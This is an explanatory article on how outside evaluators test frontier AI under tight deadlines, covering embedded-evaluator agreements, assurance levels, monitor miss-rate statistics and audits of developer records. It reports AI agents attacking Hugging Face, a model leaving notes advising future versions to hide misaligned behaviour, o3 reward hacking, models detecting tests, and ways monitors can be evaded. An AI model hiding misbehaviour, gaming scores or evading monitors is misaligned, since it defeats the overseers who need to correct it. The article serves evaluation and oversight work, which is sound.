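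Apollo also can't publish what employees say in conversation unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI gives an attestation, a formal statement that the fact is true. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken remarks by individual employees, and Apollo's right to report a refusal discourages OpenAI from refusing. But if an employee's remark is the only evidence and OpenAI won't attest to it, the public doesn't learn the fact.

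The other three agreements differ in purpose. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained using rewards. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for another test of the monitoring. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine what is missing from OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Such work may well make models safer, but it gives outsiders less to rely on.

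### Whether this is employee-level access

Critics said the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations really seemed able to talk to employees. None has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She argued that talking to employees matters because it reveals an outsider's blind spots. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

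Korbak is not a neutral witness, since OpenAI had recently fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. TecnoAndroid reports that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with METR. The dismissals still matter for the terms, because employees who know of the accusation may be reluctant to approach an evaluator even through the permitted route.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and that there is a process for obtaining official statements about what they learn informally. In its announcement, OpenAI said the access includes some of the internal resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. It also said the agreements support its commitments under the September White House accord, in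 which developers voluntarily agreed to outside assessment.

The critics are right about the promise. An employee can ask any colleague a question, but an evaluator can ask only the people on an approved list. This especially hampers a search for unknown problems, because the person who noticed something odd may work on a team that nobody thought to include. OpenAI's point about standards is weaker than it looks, since the Forum had published its five conditions two months before. But comparing evaluators with employees can obscure how far these terms exceed those of a typical pre-release review.

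### Whether an earlier start solves the problem

Embedding appeals to evaluators partly because it could end the rush before a launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further and argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late, however long they last. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. For instance, a misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, and evaluators can't learn about these by questioning a model. Models also increasingly detect tests, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

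The Hugging Face attack supports the first point. OpenAI's agents carried it out during internal testing, and Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development than any test of the final checkpoint. OpenAI's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol also support it. During training, the model began leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and misaligned behaviour from users. An evaluator with only the finished model might never have seen these instructions.

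Apollo has an interest in this argument because it was already working to become an embedded evaluator. Its description of past practice is also slightly oversimplified, since many outside evaluators tested earlier checkpoints and never received the final one. But they still got those checkpoints close to the launch, so the objection about lateness holds.

An evaluator working inside the company can still arrive too late to observe the events it is assessing. Apollo's first claim is about how OpenAI trained its models, and once a model's training has finished, Apollo can only reconstruct what happened. The third claim, about past internal use, depends on logs that OpenAI kept before anyone from Apollo arrived. An evaluator who joins in November to examine a training run from August is in much the same position as someone investigating an incident afterward, but with better access and more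 time.

Developers also have far more context on their own training runs than outside evaluators can feasibly build up. Apollo Research concedes this, but argues that outsiders can compensate by pooling expertise in detecting deception across several developers. That will work only if such assessments become normal throughout the industry.

An early finding also doesn't settle what the developer releases. If the developer changes the model in response, somebody has to test the new version, and that may again fall in the last fortnight. Embedded evaluators would at least start that fortnight with working tools and knowledge of the system, so they could concentrate on what had changed. But the developer can still launch a model after evaluators report a fault. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or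 resources, or if their findings carry little weight with the developer.

### A thin check or none

Most evaluators will continue to receive offers like the one in the invented case. The usual argument for accepting is that a thin check is better than none, and there is good evidence that short checks find real faults. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a general method of getting around its safeguards, in six hours of expert red teaming. METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks with one researcher each. OpenAI says it has dealt with the faults in both cases. If the evaluators had refused because they had too little time, OpenAI might have launched, or carried on, without knowing about the faults.

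The argument against accepting is that a limited check gives a release undeserved credibility. The GPT-5.5 case supports this too. OpenAI said its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the final safeguards, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs to the monitoring either. A customer who hears only that a respected institute tested the safeguards will think better of them than the evidence justifies. METR faced a similar problem with GPT-4 and had to explain that it had not audited the model.

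These arguments concern different uses of the same work. A brief review is much better at finding faults than at showing that there are none. The harm comes when a brief review finds few faults and readers take that as evidence that few exist.

An evaluator can prevent much of this harm by refusing to draw the reassuring conclusion. Apollo apparently did so with Claude Opus 4.6, whose checkpoints it received less than two weeks before the release. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* quotes Apollo as saying that preliminary testing found no egregious misalignment, but that the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo therefore did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without "substantial further experiments". Such a statement avoids falsely reassuring readers, but an evaluator can make it only if it has the right to publish it, so the publication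 terms matter more to this decision than the exact number of days.

An evaluator might refuse a short deadline because developers have no reason to offer twenty days if every evaluator accepts ten. A single refusal is unlikely to change that, since the developer can hire a less demanding evaluator or launch without one. A joint refusal by the few organisations able to do the work would have more effect, and a common standard such as AEF-1 gives them shared grounds for refusing. The AI Evaluator Forum lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters of the standard. An evaluator that may have to refuse should check that any confidentiality agreement it signs for the negotiations allows it to disclose the refusal afterwards.

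The team of four asks for 20 working days, citing the Code, and the developer says the launch date can't move. The developer's first draft of the terms would let the developer announce that independent experts had verified the monitor, while the team could publish nothing without permission. The team should refuse those terms, because it would be lending its name to a claim that five days of testing can't support. The developer then agrees that the team may publish its methods, how many days it had, which parts of the claim it didn't test and where every redaction falls, and that any announcement will use wording the team has approved. The developer also promises to provide records of where the agent runs and to have the two engineers answer questions within a day. The team accepts these terms on condition that it can narrow the claim to something it has time to check.

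## Narrowing the question to what the time allows

Nobody can establish in ten days that an AI model is safe. UK AISI considers the science too young for independent evaluations to certify any system as safe, and describes them as a snapshot of what a system can do and where it is vulnerable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. An evaluator with little time therefore needs a narrower question, for which the available evidence could support either a yes or a no.

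### From a worry to a claim

In its September 2026 design for embedded evaluations, Apollo Research proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Apollo's own work began with a broader worry about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Because people use that word for several things, Apollo narrowed the question to whether models ever try to subvert their developers. It then asked what a developer must be able to say with confidence before it can safely continue, and arrived at the four claims about training, testing, internal use and detectable reasoning that it is now assessing at OpenAI.

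Some of these claims are much easier to refute than to confirm. A single logged attempt at subversion would refute the claim that models never attempted it, but confirming the claim would take complete logs and a reliable way to search them. The method's drawback is that nobody examines what the claims leave out. For example, all four could be true of a model that carelessly deletes a customer's files without intending to subvert anyone.

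*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, similarly advises evaluators running simpler tests to decide why they are testing, define precisely what they want to measure, and acknowledge what the definition excludes. If what they want to measure has several components, it recommends measuring each separately.

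According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French institute INESIA advises evaluators with limited resources to start by establishing who will make the decision that their work will inform and which results would change what happens next. They should then run light tests to see whether there is any signal worth pursuing, and report the limitations clearly.

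The invented team of four can apply this advice to the developer's claim that its monitor covers all internal use of the coding agent and catches at least 95% of the agent's attempts to get around security restrictions. The team asks the developer what it would do if the claim were false. The developer replies that it would cut the agent off from its most sensitive systems until the monitor was repaired. It would do this whether the monitor missed 10% of attempts or 20%, and would do nothing if the monitor missed 2% or 4%. The team therefore only needs to find out whether the miss rate is above 5%.

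The original sentence also contains two claims, which the team separates and rewrites:

1. The monitor supplied on the first day raises an alarm on at least 95% of the attempts that the supplied agent makes to get around file and network restrictions in the team's scenarios.
2. The monitor was running in every place where the developer's records show staff using the agent during the past month.

Both are narrower than what the developer wanted to announce, but the team could find either of them false within ten days.

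The team starts with a light test, running 20 simple attempts past the monitor. If the monitor misses five or more, the 95% claim is almost certainly false, since a monitor that caught at least 95% of such attempts would miss that many less than 0.3% of the time. The team could then stop measuring and find out what the missed attempts have in common. If the monitor catches all 20, the team moves on to harder attempts.

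### How much assurance a short review can give

Readers also need to know how much confidence the review was designed to give. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. The costs are their rough estimates, and they date each level's readiness from January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | What it covers | What it takes on trust | Readiness |
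|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | One system, through queries to several versions, with some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says | Feasible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | One or more systems and the company's wider practices; auditors repeat some internal tests | That the areas sampled are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditors | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
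| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | In principle everything the company does, with access to the models' internal workings | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Not yet feasible; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, including the computing hardware, with checks designed to expose deliberate deception | That nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks | Not yet feasible; possibly late 2027 |

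At AAL-1, auditors can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They would probably miss an ability that only skilled elicitation reveals, or a training run the company hadn't mentioned. At AAL-2, they draw their conclusions mainly from evidence they gathered themselves, so they can also find out whether the company picked its most flattering test results. Only the two highest levels address deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

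Accountants have long offered two levels of assurance. When they audit a company's annual accounts, they give reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. When they only review accounts, mostly by questioning managers and looking for figures that don't fit, they give limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues borrow the term "limited assurance" for AAL-1, and concede that some other fields would not call such work an audit.

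Reasonable assurance probably falls between two of the four levels, AAL-2 and AAL-3. AAL-2 comes close because its auditors rely mainly on direct evidence, but they assume the company is not deceiving them, whereas financial auditors have to plan for possible fraud. The comparison also gives AI evaluators a little too much credit, because financial auditors can check accounts against settled accounting rules, and AI evaluators have no comparable rule for how often a monitor may fail.

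Ten working days is less than the few weeks typical of AAL-1, so the invented team should not claim even that level for the agent as a whole. It can study one claim in more depth than AAL-1 requires, but that doesn't provide the confidence about a system or a company that the levels describe. Apollo's four months at OpenAI resemble AAL-2 in length and in much of the access, though AAL-2 also covers the company's practices more broadly.

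### Dividing the 40 person-days

| Work | Person-days | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 8 | Gets accounts working, checks the test environment, writes and tries out scenarios, runs the light test |
| Tests | 16 | Runs the agent and monitor together, improves the prompts, reads the records of the runs |
| Documents and interviews | 10 | Compares where the agent runs with where the monitor runs, and questions the two engineers |
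| Report | 6 | Writes the draft, answers requests for redactions, corrects errors |

This budget provides 26 person-days for investigation, because two people can write the draft while the others continue investigating, and the team keeps working while the developer checks for confidential material. If the whole team did one job at a time, it would have only 20. The team has to agree with the developer in advance that it can add late findings to the draft.

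Eight person-days of set-up is a reasonable amount, because a badly built test can still go wrong when the question is well chosen. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes how OpenAI and the evaluation firm Irregular ran a hacking exercise in an environment that was supposed to be isolated but could reach the internet. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one.

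Reading takes up most of the 16 days of testing. Computing is often cheap by comparison. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or less than $2 each, although the cost of identical tasks could vary 33-fold depending on how the agent was set up. Some tests cost far more. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, mentions agents that cost tens of thousands of dollars to evaluate on a single hacking benchmark. It also warns evaluators to examine everything the agent did and not just the outcome, because the agent may have taken a shortcut. If reading one run carefully takes half an hour, 59 runs take about four person-days and 299 take almost 19, which is more than the team has for all its testing.

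AI systems can help with the reading, but the team shouldn't count on them to replace its own. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits, and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026).

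To stay within 40 days, the team drops four things. It won't run general tests of the agent's abilities, because the results wouldn't change what the developer does about the monitor. It won't test attempts that take several days, because it could complete too few of them to learn much. It won't train the agent further to evade the monitor, which would be the best way to find the monitor's limits but would use up most of the testing time. And it won't look for uses of the agent that are missing from the developer's records. The last two omissions are serious, and readers need to know about them, because a hostile agent or an unrecorded use could defeat the monitor even if both narrowed claims were true.

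### What a clean set of tests proves

Suppose the monitor catches every attempt the team tries. As with the rare misbehaviour discussed earlier, a monitor that misses a proportion *p* of independent attempts catches all *n* with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A monitor that misses exactly 5% would catch 59 out of 59 with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, and a worse monitor would be less likely to do so. After 59 catches without a miss, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 5%. Here, 95% confidence means that a monitor that misses 5% or more would pass such a test less than one time in twenty.

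To find the number of tests for any other rate, set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for *n*:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For a rate of 5% this gives 58.4, which rounds up to 59 tests. For 1% it gives 298.1, which rounds up to 299. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the answer is roughly 3/*p*, so a bound five times as tight takes about five times as many tests.

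The team has to count attempts to get around a restriction, and the agent may not make one in every run. If it tries in one run out of ten, 59 attempts will take about 590 runs. The team can save time by instructing the agent to try, but an agent told to break a rule may behave differently from one that decides to on its own.

A miss doesn't necessarily refute the claim. A good monitor that misses only 2% of attempts would catch all 59 just 30% of the time. One to six misses would leave the 95% claim undecided, and it would take seven or more to reject it with similar confidence. The team could instead plan for 93 attempts and accept one miss, which supports the same bound, but it has to choose before testing. If it starts with 59 and adds 34 more only after seeing one miss, passing the monitor if those are clean, a monitor that misses exactly 5% has about a 7.5% chance of passing instead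 of about 5%. UK AISI's optstop tool is a legitimate way to save time because it ends a test once the estimate reaches a precision the evaluator set in advance. In UK AISI's trials, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs.

Small samples can miss real problems. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest* reports that METR found o3 engaged in reward hacking, meaning that it cheated the scoring instead of doing the task, in about 1–2% of test cases. In one case it rewrote the computer's timing functions so that its program appeared to run extremely fast. An evaluator with 59 runs would have had a 30% to 55% chance of seeing no cheating. A short review would almost always miss rarer events. SC Media reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking evaluations and found three cases in which models had reached real systems.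 At that rate, 299 runs would have about a 0.6% chance of including at least one such case.

### When the bound fails

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If the team runs six scenarios about ten times each, and whether the monitor fails depends mostly on the scenario, the effective number of tests is closer to six than 59. Six tests without a miss only show that the miss rate is likely below about 39%. Irregular traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to one fault in one scenario, so an evaluator could have run every other scenario thousands of times without finding it. A team short of time will usually learn more from running a new scenario than from repeating an old one.

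The test cases also have to resemble real use. Suppose 80% of the agent's real attempts are of the kind the team tested, and the monitor catches them all, but it misses half of the other 20%, which are of a kind the team didn't think of. The real miss rate is then 10%, twice what the developer claimed, and more tests of the first kind would not reveal it. Singapore's AI safety institute says that tests must reflect a system's purpose and how people really use it. The team could ask the two engineers for examples of past attempts and model its scenarios on those, though this would cover only the attempts somebody noticed.

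A model that recognises the test can undermine the bound however many scenarios the team uses. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn (2025), puts awareness of being tested at 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. Models behaved worse when researchers removed this awareness and better when they induced it. If an agent recognises a fifth of the tests and behaves well in all of those, only about 47 of 59 clean runs are informative, and the bound rises from 5% to about 6%, which is tolerable. But if the agent recognises nearly all of them, the clean results show only how it behaves when it knows it is being tested. In the invented case, an agent that suspects a test might make only clumsy attempts, which would make the monitor look better than it is.

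The team can check for this with fairly little effort. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants at a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety work, and also measured whether the models could tell tests from real use. The team of four could similarly search the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested, and ask it to tell test scenarios from real tasks. Neither method would catch awareness that an agent keeps out of its written reasoning and conceals when asked. Apollo Research (2026) argues that detecting such awareness requires access to a model's internal workings, which this team doesn't have.

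Poor elicitation also weakens the bound, because the bound applies only to the agent as the team prompted it. A better-prompted agent might find ways past the monitor that the team never saw.

A clean result is good evidence only if the test would have caught the fault. Redwood Research describes two ways to check this. Evaluators can test whether the model is capable of fooling the test, or they can plant the bad behaviour in a similar model and see whether the test catches it. Redwood also argues that the capability tests and planted-fault exercises developers now use don't strongly support their alignment assessments. Four people with ten days can't train a model with a planted fault, but they can switch the monitor off for a few runs and confirm that their scoring records every attempt as a miss. They can also ask for attempts that the monitor previously missed and include them in the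 tests. This takes an hour or two and guards against a broken test that produces perfect results.

### What to cut first

Sooner or later the team will lose a day to a broken account or an engineer who is busy with the launch. It will make better choices if it has already decided what to cut. A sensible order is:

1. Tests whose results would not change the decision.
2. Precision beyond what the decision requires, such as the 240 further attempts that would tighten the bound from 5% to 1%.
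3. Repeats of scenarios that have already given consistent results.
4. A whole claim, starting with the one that matters least to the decision.
5. The variety of scenarios for the claims that remain.

The team should cut other work before it stops checking its own test, confirming which version of the system it has, or reading through odd results, because without these steps it can't interpret anything else. It should also keep the day set aside for listing what it didn't examine.

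The fourth step helps readers, who can notice a missing claim more easily than a test that was too thin to have found anything. It is also the hardest step to accept, because two half-tested claims look like more work than one tested properly. BetterEvaluation's *Consider the implications of the resources available and specific constraints*, a guide for people who evaluate public programmes, warns that an evaluation with fewer questions may no longer meet the needs of the people it was for. The guide therefore recommends setting priorities carefully, and for that the team can return to INESIA's question about the decision. If the developer is deciding how far to trust the monitor, an unmonitored part of the company could matter more than whether the miss rate is 5% or 6%. The team should therefore keep time for the comparison of records, even if it has to cut some tests.

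### When a narrow scope hides a bad answer

A developer can use the same reasoning to steer evaluators away from a fault. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways a sound finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the whole. Auditors may examine the best-behaved system while a riskier one runs elsewhere, or test settings the company later changes. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may still cause harm once somebody connects it to other software. These mistakes can also happen innocently, because evaluators tend to examine whatever is easiest to see.

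When a developer asks to exclude something, the timing of the request and the time it would save can help show whether the developer is short of time or avoiding a bad result. An evaluator should be suspicious if the developer removes a question after the first bad result, or excludes something that would take an hour to test. It is also a bad sign if the developer's reason for an exclusion keeps changing, or if the developer wants to announce the original broad claim after agreeing to a narrow one. If the developer in the invented case offered records from every department except the one with the most powerful version of the agent, and said there was no time for that one, the team could offer to drop another department instead, which a developer concerned only about time would have little reason to refuse.

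Some critics saw signs of this in OpenAI's agreements of November 2026. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, points out that OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. But the terms that Mowshowitz quotes don't look like an attempt to direct METR to an easy target. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run to date, set its own priorities within the agreed access, and look for failures that the company's tests may have missed. The narrower scope leaves other training runs unexamined, and outsiders can't tell whether those would have looked worse. But they know that METR asked for more, which is information that readers of most short reviews never get. The team of four can give its readers the same information by publishing the developer's original claim beside the two it tested and saying who asked for each change.

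## Checking what the developer says

The team of four depends on the developer's records for its claim about where the monitor was running last month. The developer has also handed over 400 incident records, each describing an attempt by the agent to get around a restriction during ordinary work and whether the monitor raised an alarm. The team has ten person-days for documents and interviews, far too few to check everything it has received.

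### Ranking the statements

To choose which of the developer's statements to check, the team can draft its conclusion first, then list every statement that has to be true for the conclusion to hold. Much of a 30-page report will have no bearing on it. Working backwards also reveals unwritten assumptions, such as that the monitor the team received is the one the developer uses. The team then considers how much of the conclusion it would have to rewrite if each statement were false, and first checks those that would require the most rewriting.

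| Statement | If it were false | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The team has the same version of the monitor as the company is running | The team's tests would be about a different system | Compare the digital fingerprints of the two copies (short codes that change if anything in a file changes) |
| The monitor was running at the places and times the developer's records show | The claim about coverage would fail | Trace a random selection of places and days to the monitor's raw logs |
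| The developer did not train the agent on scenarios like the team's | Good results might only reflect practice at the test | Search the training settings, interview engineers separately, get an attestation |
| The incident records describe past attempts correctly | The team's scenarios, modelled on those attempts, would be less realistic | Trace a random sample to the raw logs |
| The monitor caught 97% of attempts in the developer's own tests | Little would change, because the team runs its own tests | Rerun a few if there is time |

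The 97% figure is probably the most prominent number in the developer's report, but the team checks it last because it hardly affects the team's conclusion. The team can check a statement out of order if doing so takes very little time or effort. If the team runs out of time, the statements it hasn't verified will mostly be the ones that matter least.

The table omits the statement that the developer's list of places is complete, because the team's claim covers only the places in the records. Readers may overlook that limit, so the team should still ask the developer to attest that the list is complete, and should state that it did not verify this.

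### Matching the check to the statement

A test score is the easiest kind of statement to check, because the team can repeat part of the test. Suppose the developer reports that the monitor caught 485 of 500 attempts, and the team reruns 30 of them, chosen at random. If the monitor really catches 97%, it would miss four or more of the 30 only about 1% of the time, so four misses would be good reason to doubt the score. However, a rerun this small usually won't distinguish 97% from 94%, and it repeats any mistake in the developer's scoring. The team should also score some of the original runs itself from the raw records.

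The team can't repeat the agent's training, which may have taken months. It can search the training settings and data for anything that resembles its own tests, and put the same specific questions to the two engineers separately. Honest people will remember some details differently, but if one engineer says the agent practised on escape scenarios and the other says it never saw any, the team has to look further. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) provide interview questions for everyone with a stake in a system, from its leaders and designers to its end users. They tried their method on a document-tagging tool and a housing-allocation tool, which are much simpler than a frontier model. Interviewing such a wide range of people would still help here, because the people who operate a monitor may know of failures that its designers never heard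 of.

The claim that there were no other incidents is harder to check because no single document can confirm it. The team has to look for traces that an unreported incident would have left, such as help desk requests or sudden changes to the agent's access. It would help if companies kept proper records. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

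If these methods can't settle a question, the team can ask for an attestation, which lets an evaluator cite a fact it can't establish itself, as in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. An attestation makes someone answerable for the statement, but it doesn't make it more likely that they looked properly. A company that had never looked for other incidents could truthfully say, "We are not aware of any other incidents." An attestation should therefore state who is making it, what period it covers and what that person searched.

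### The auditing rule on company records

Financial auditors also depend on records from the company they are checking. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, requires auditors who use information produced by the company to test either the information's accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over them. Auditors must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for their purpose. Asking employees is not enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control works.

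According to the standard, evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, evidence auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly, and originals are more reliable than copies. Gathering more evidence of the same poor kind doesn't make up for its poor quality. An AI evaluator who receives ten summaries of the same test from the developer therefore has little more to go on than one who receives a single summary, and would do better to ask for the raw results.

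AI evaluators can use the distinction AS 1105 draws between accuracy and completeness, although the standard doesn't bind them and few could satisfy it in ten days. Records are accurate if they describe events correctly, and complete if they leave none out. To test accuracy, the team picks a record and checks it against the log behind it. To test completeness, the team starts with an event that should have produced a record and looks for that record in the file. This is harder because the team first has to learn of the event from a source outside the file. The developer usually holds those sources too, and an incident that nobody noticed may not appear in any of them.

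Testing controls directly can save time in a short review. The team could have the agent make 20 harmless attempts to get around a restriction from an ordinary staff account, then count the new incident records. If there are fewer than 20, the system is failing to record some incidents. A full count shows that recording works now, but somebody could still have deleted earlier records.

### Sampling 400 incident records

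Suppose that 8 of the 400 incident records are wrong, for example because they credit the monitor with an alarm it never raised. The team doesn't know this and checks a random sample of 40 against the raw logs. It finds no errors only if all eight wrong records are among the 360 it leaves out. The chance of that is 360/400 for one wrong record, then 359/399 for the next, and so on:

(360/400) × (359/399) × … × (353/393) ≈ 0.427

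The team therefore has a 1 − 0.427, or about 57%, chance of finding at least one wrong record. With a sample of 80, the calculation is:

(320/400) × (319/399) × … × (313/393) ≈ 0.165

That raises the chance to about 84%. To reach 95%, the team would have to check 124 records. At half an hour per record, checking 40 would take two and a half person-days, 80 would take five, and 124 would take almost eight of the ten available.

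A random sample will probably miss a single important error. If only one record in a file of 400 is wrong, and it conceals the worst incident of the year, a random sample of 40 has a one in ten chance of including it. The team should also choose some records deliberately, such as those of the most serious incidents and any that were edited later. AS 1105 allows auditors to select items this way but not to project the results onto the whole file, so the team still needs the random sample to estimate how many records are wrong.

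Suppose a developer hands over 400 incident records, all of them correct, but leaves out another 20. An evaluator can't find the missing records by sampling the file, or even by reading all of it. If somebody removed the most embarrassing incidents, the remaining records might look unusually reliable.

The team can find such a gap only by starting from another list, such as the alarms in the monitor's raw logs. If each of the 420 incidents raised one alarm, and the team looked for the records of 59 alarms chosen at random, it would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20 missing incidents. But incidents that the monitor didn't detect raised no alarm, and the team most wants to know about these. To find them, it needs a source that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as reports from staff who saw the agent do something odd.

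### What METR took on trust about GPT-5

After testing GPT-5 in August 2025, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to be dangerous, whether because the models sped up AI research enormously or because they acquired resources and evaded shutdown without human help. METR relied partly on its own tests and its reading of the model's reasoning, and partly on OpenAI's assertions about the model's expected capabilities, the pressures in its training, elicitation, and the access and tools it had. Automated monitoring of the reasoning caught many cases of cheating, and METR says this monitoring helped show that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

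METR's other evidence depends on OpenAI's assertions about how it trained GPT-5. If training had taught GPT-5 to hide its plans, its written reasoning could look innocent whatever those plans were, and METR would have learned much less by reading it. METR can't use GPT-5's written reasoning to verify OpenAI's assertions, because that reasoning is informative only if the assertions are true.

Readers can't see exactly what OpenAI promised. In an online comment on METR's behalf, Lucas Sato said that the redactions included details and specific language from the assurance checklist, and that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions. METR disclosed more about a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, by publishing a summary of OpenAI's assurances. OpenAI said, among other things, that there was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning, that it knew of no evidence directly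 contradicting METR's core results, and that it had shared any techniques or tools known to improve performance drastically. METR says it did not verify these statements and assumed they were true.

The wording of such assurances matters. "Direct" leaves room for indirect pressure, and "known" covers only what someone at OpenAI had noticed. METR could partly test some of the statements. For example, it compared its own tools with OpenAI's and found that its own seemed to get better results. It had no such test for what happened in training. Its conclusion is therefore reasonable for readers who trust OpenAI's account of training, but readers who don't should give it less weight.

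In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to a questionnaire for GPT-5.6 Sol, along with the final model and its raw reasoning (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve what METR published.

### A review of Anthropic's risk report

In February 2026, METR reviewed a written argument by Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the document on 11 February, six days after releasing the model, and METR returned a draft review two weeks later. METR saw the five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and it got answers to more than two dozen questions.

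METR compared a survey result in Anthropic's risk report with the model's public system card, which anyone could have checked. According to the risk report, 0 of 16 surveyed employees believed the model could, with better tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR found in the system card that three of them had originally said this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR considered the "0 of 16" somewhat overstated and thought the follow-up might have put pressure on those five. The figure accurately counted the final answers, but the risk report left out the changes, which readers needed to know about to interpret it. METR also doubted that a small survey would reliably detect dangerous new abilities, and recommended more rigorous tests.

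METR had to take some of Anthropic's other answers on trust. It withdrew several objections after private explanations, and downgraded another about an automated scan of the training tasks. The scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and Anthropic said its staff had done a basic review of these and found them no more worrying than the rest. Under AS 1105, such answers alone would not be enough to conclude that a control works. METR marks where private answers changed its mind, so readers who trust Anthropic less can restore the objections.

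Anthropic also told METR about methodological problems in its own experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. It said the model probably performed worse than reported, which was slightly reassuring because a model that is worse at acting unnoticed is less dangerous. But the admission also made METR a little more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. METR was right to respond this way, because Anthropic had designed and checked those experiments too.

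METR eventually agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It says it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This evidence came from outside Anthropic's documents, but METR had it only because the review was late, and a reviewer working before a release would not have it.

Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's review, and METR then removed two significant and six minor objections. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions and recommends reading its review of the original, which shows what the developer had claimed before anyone challenged it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether. METR says that the only redaction was a rewording of one minor point, and that it hopes to avoid a general veto in future.

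### The records of the Hugging Face attack

METR's investigation of the summer's attack on Hugging Face shows how much a reviewer can gain by questioning whether the records are complete. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the team was made up of METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free credits for running its models. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six after OpenAI invited them back twice.

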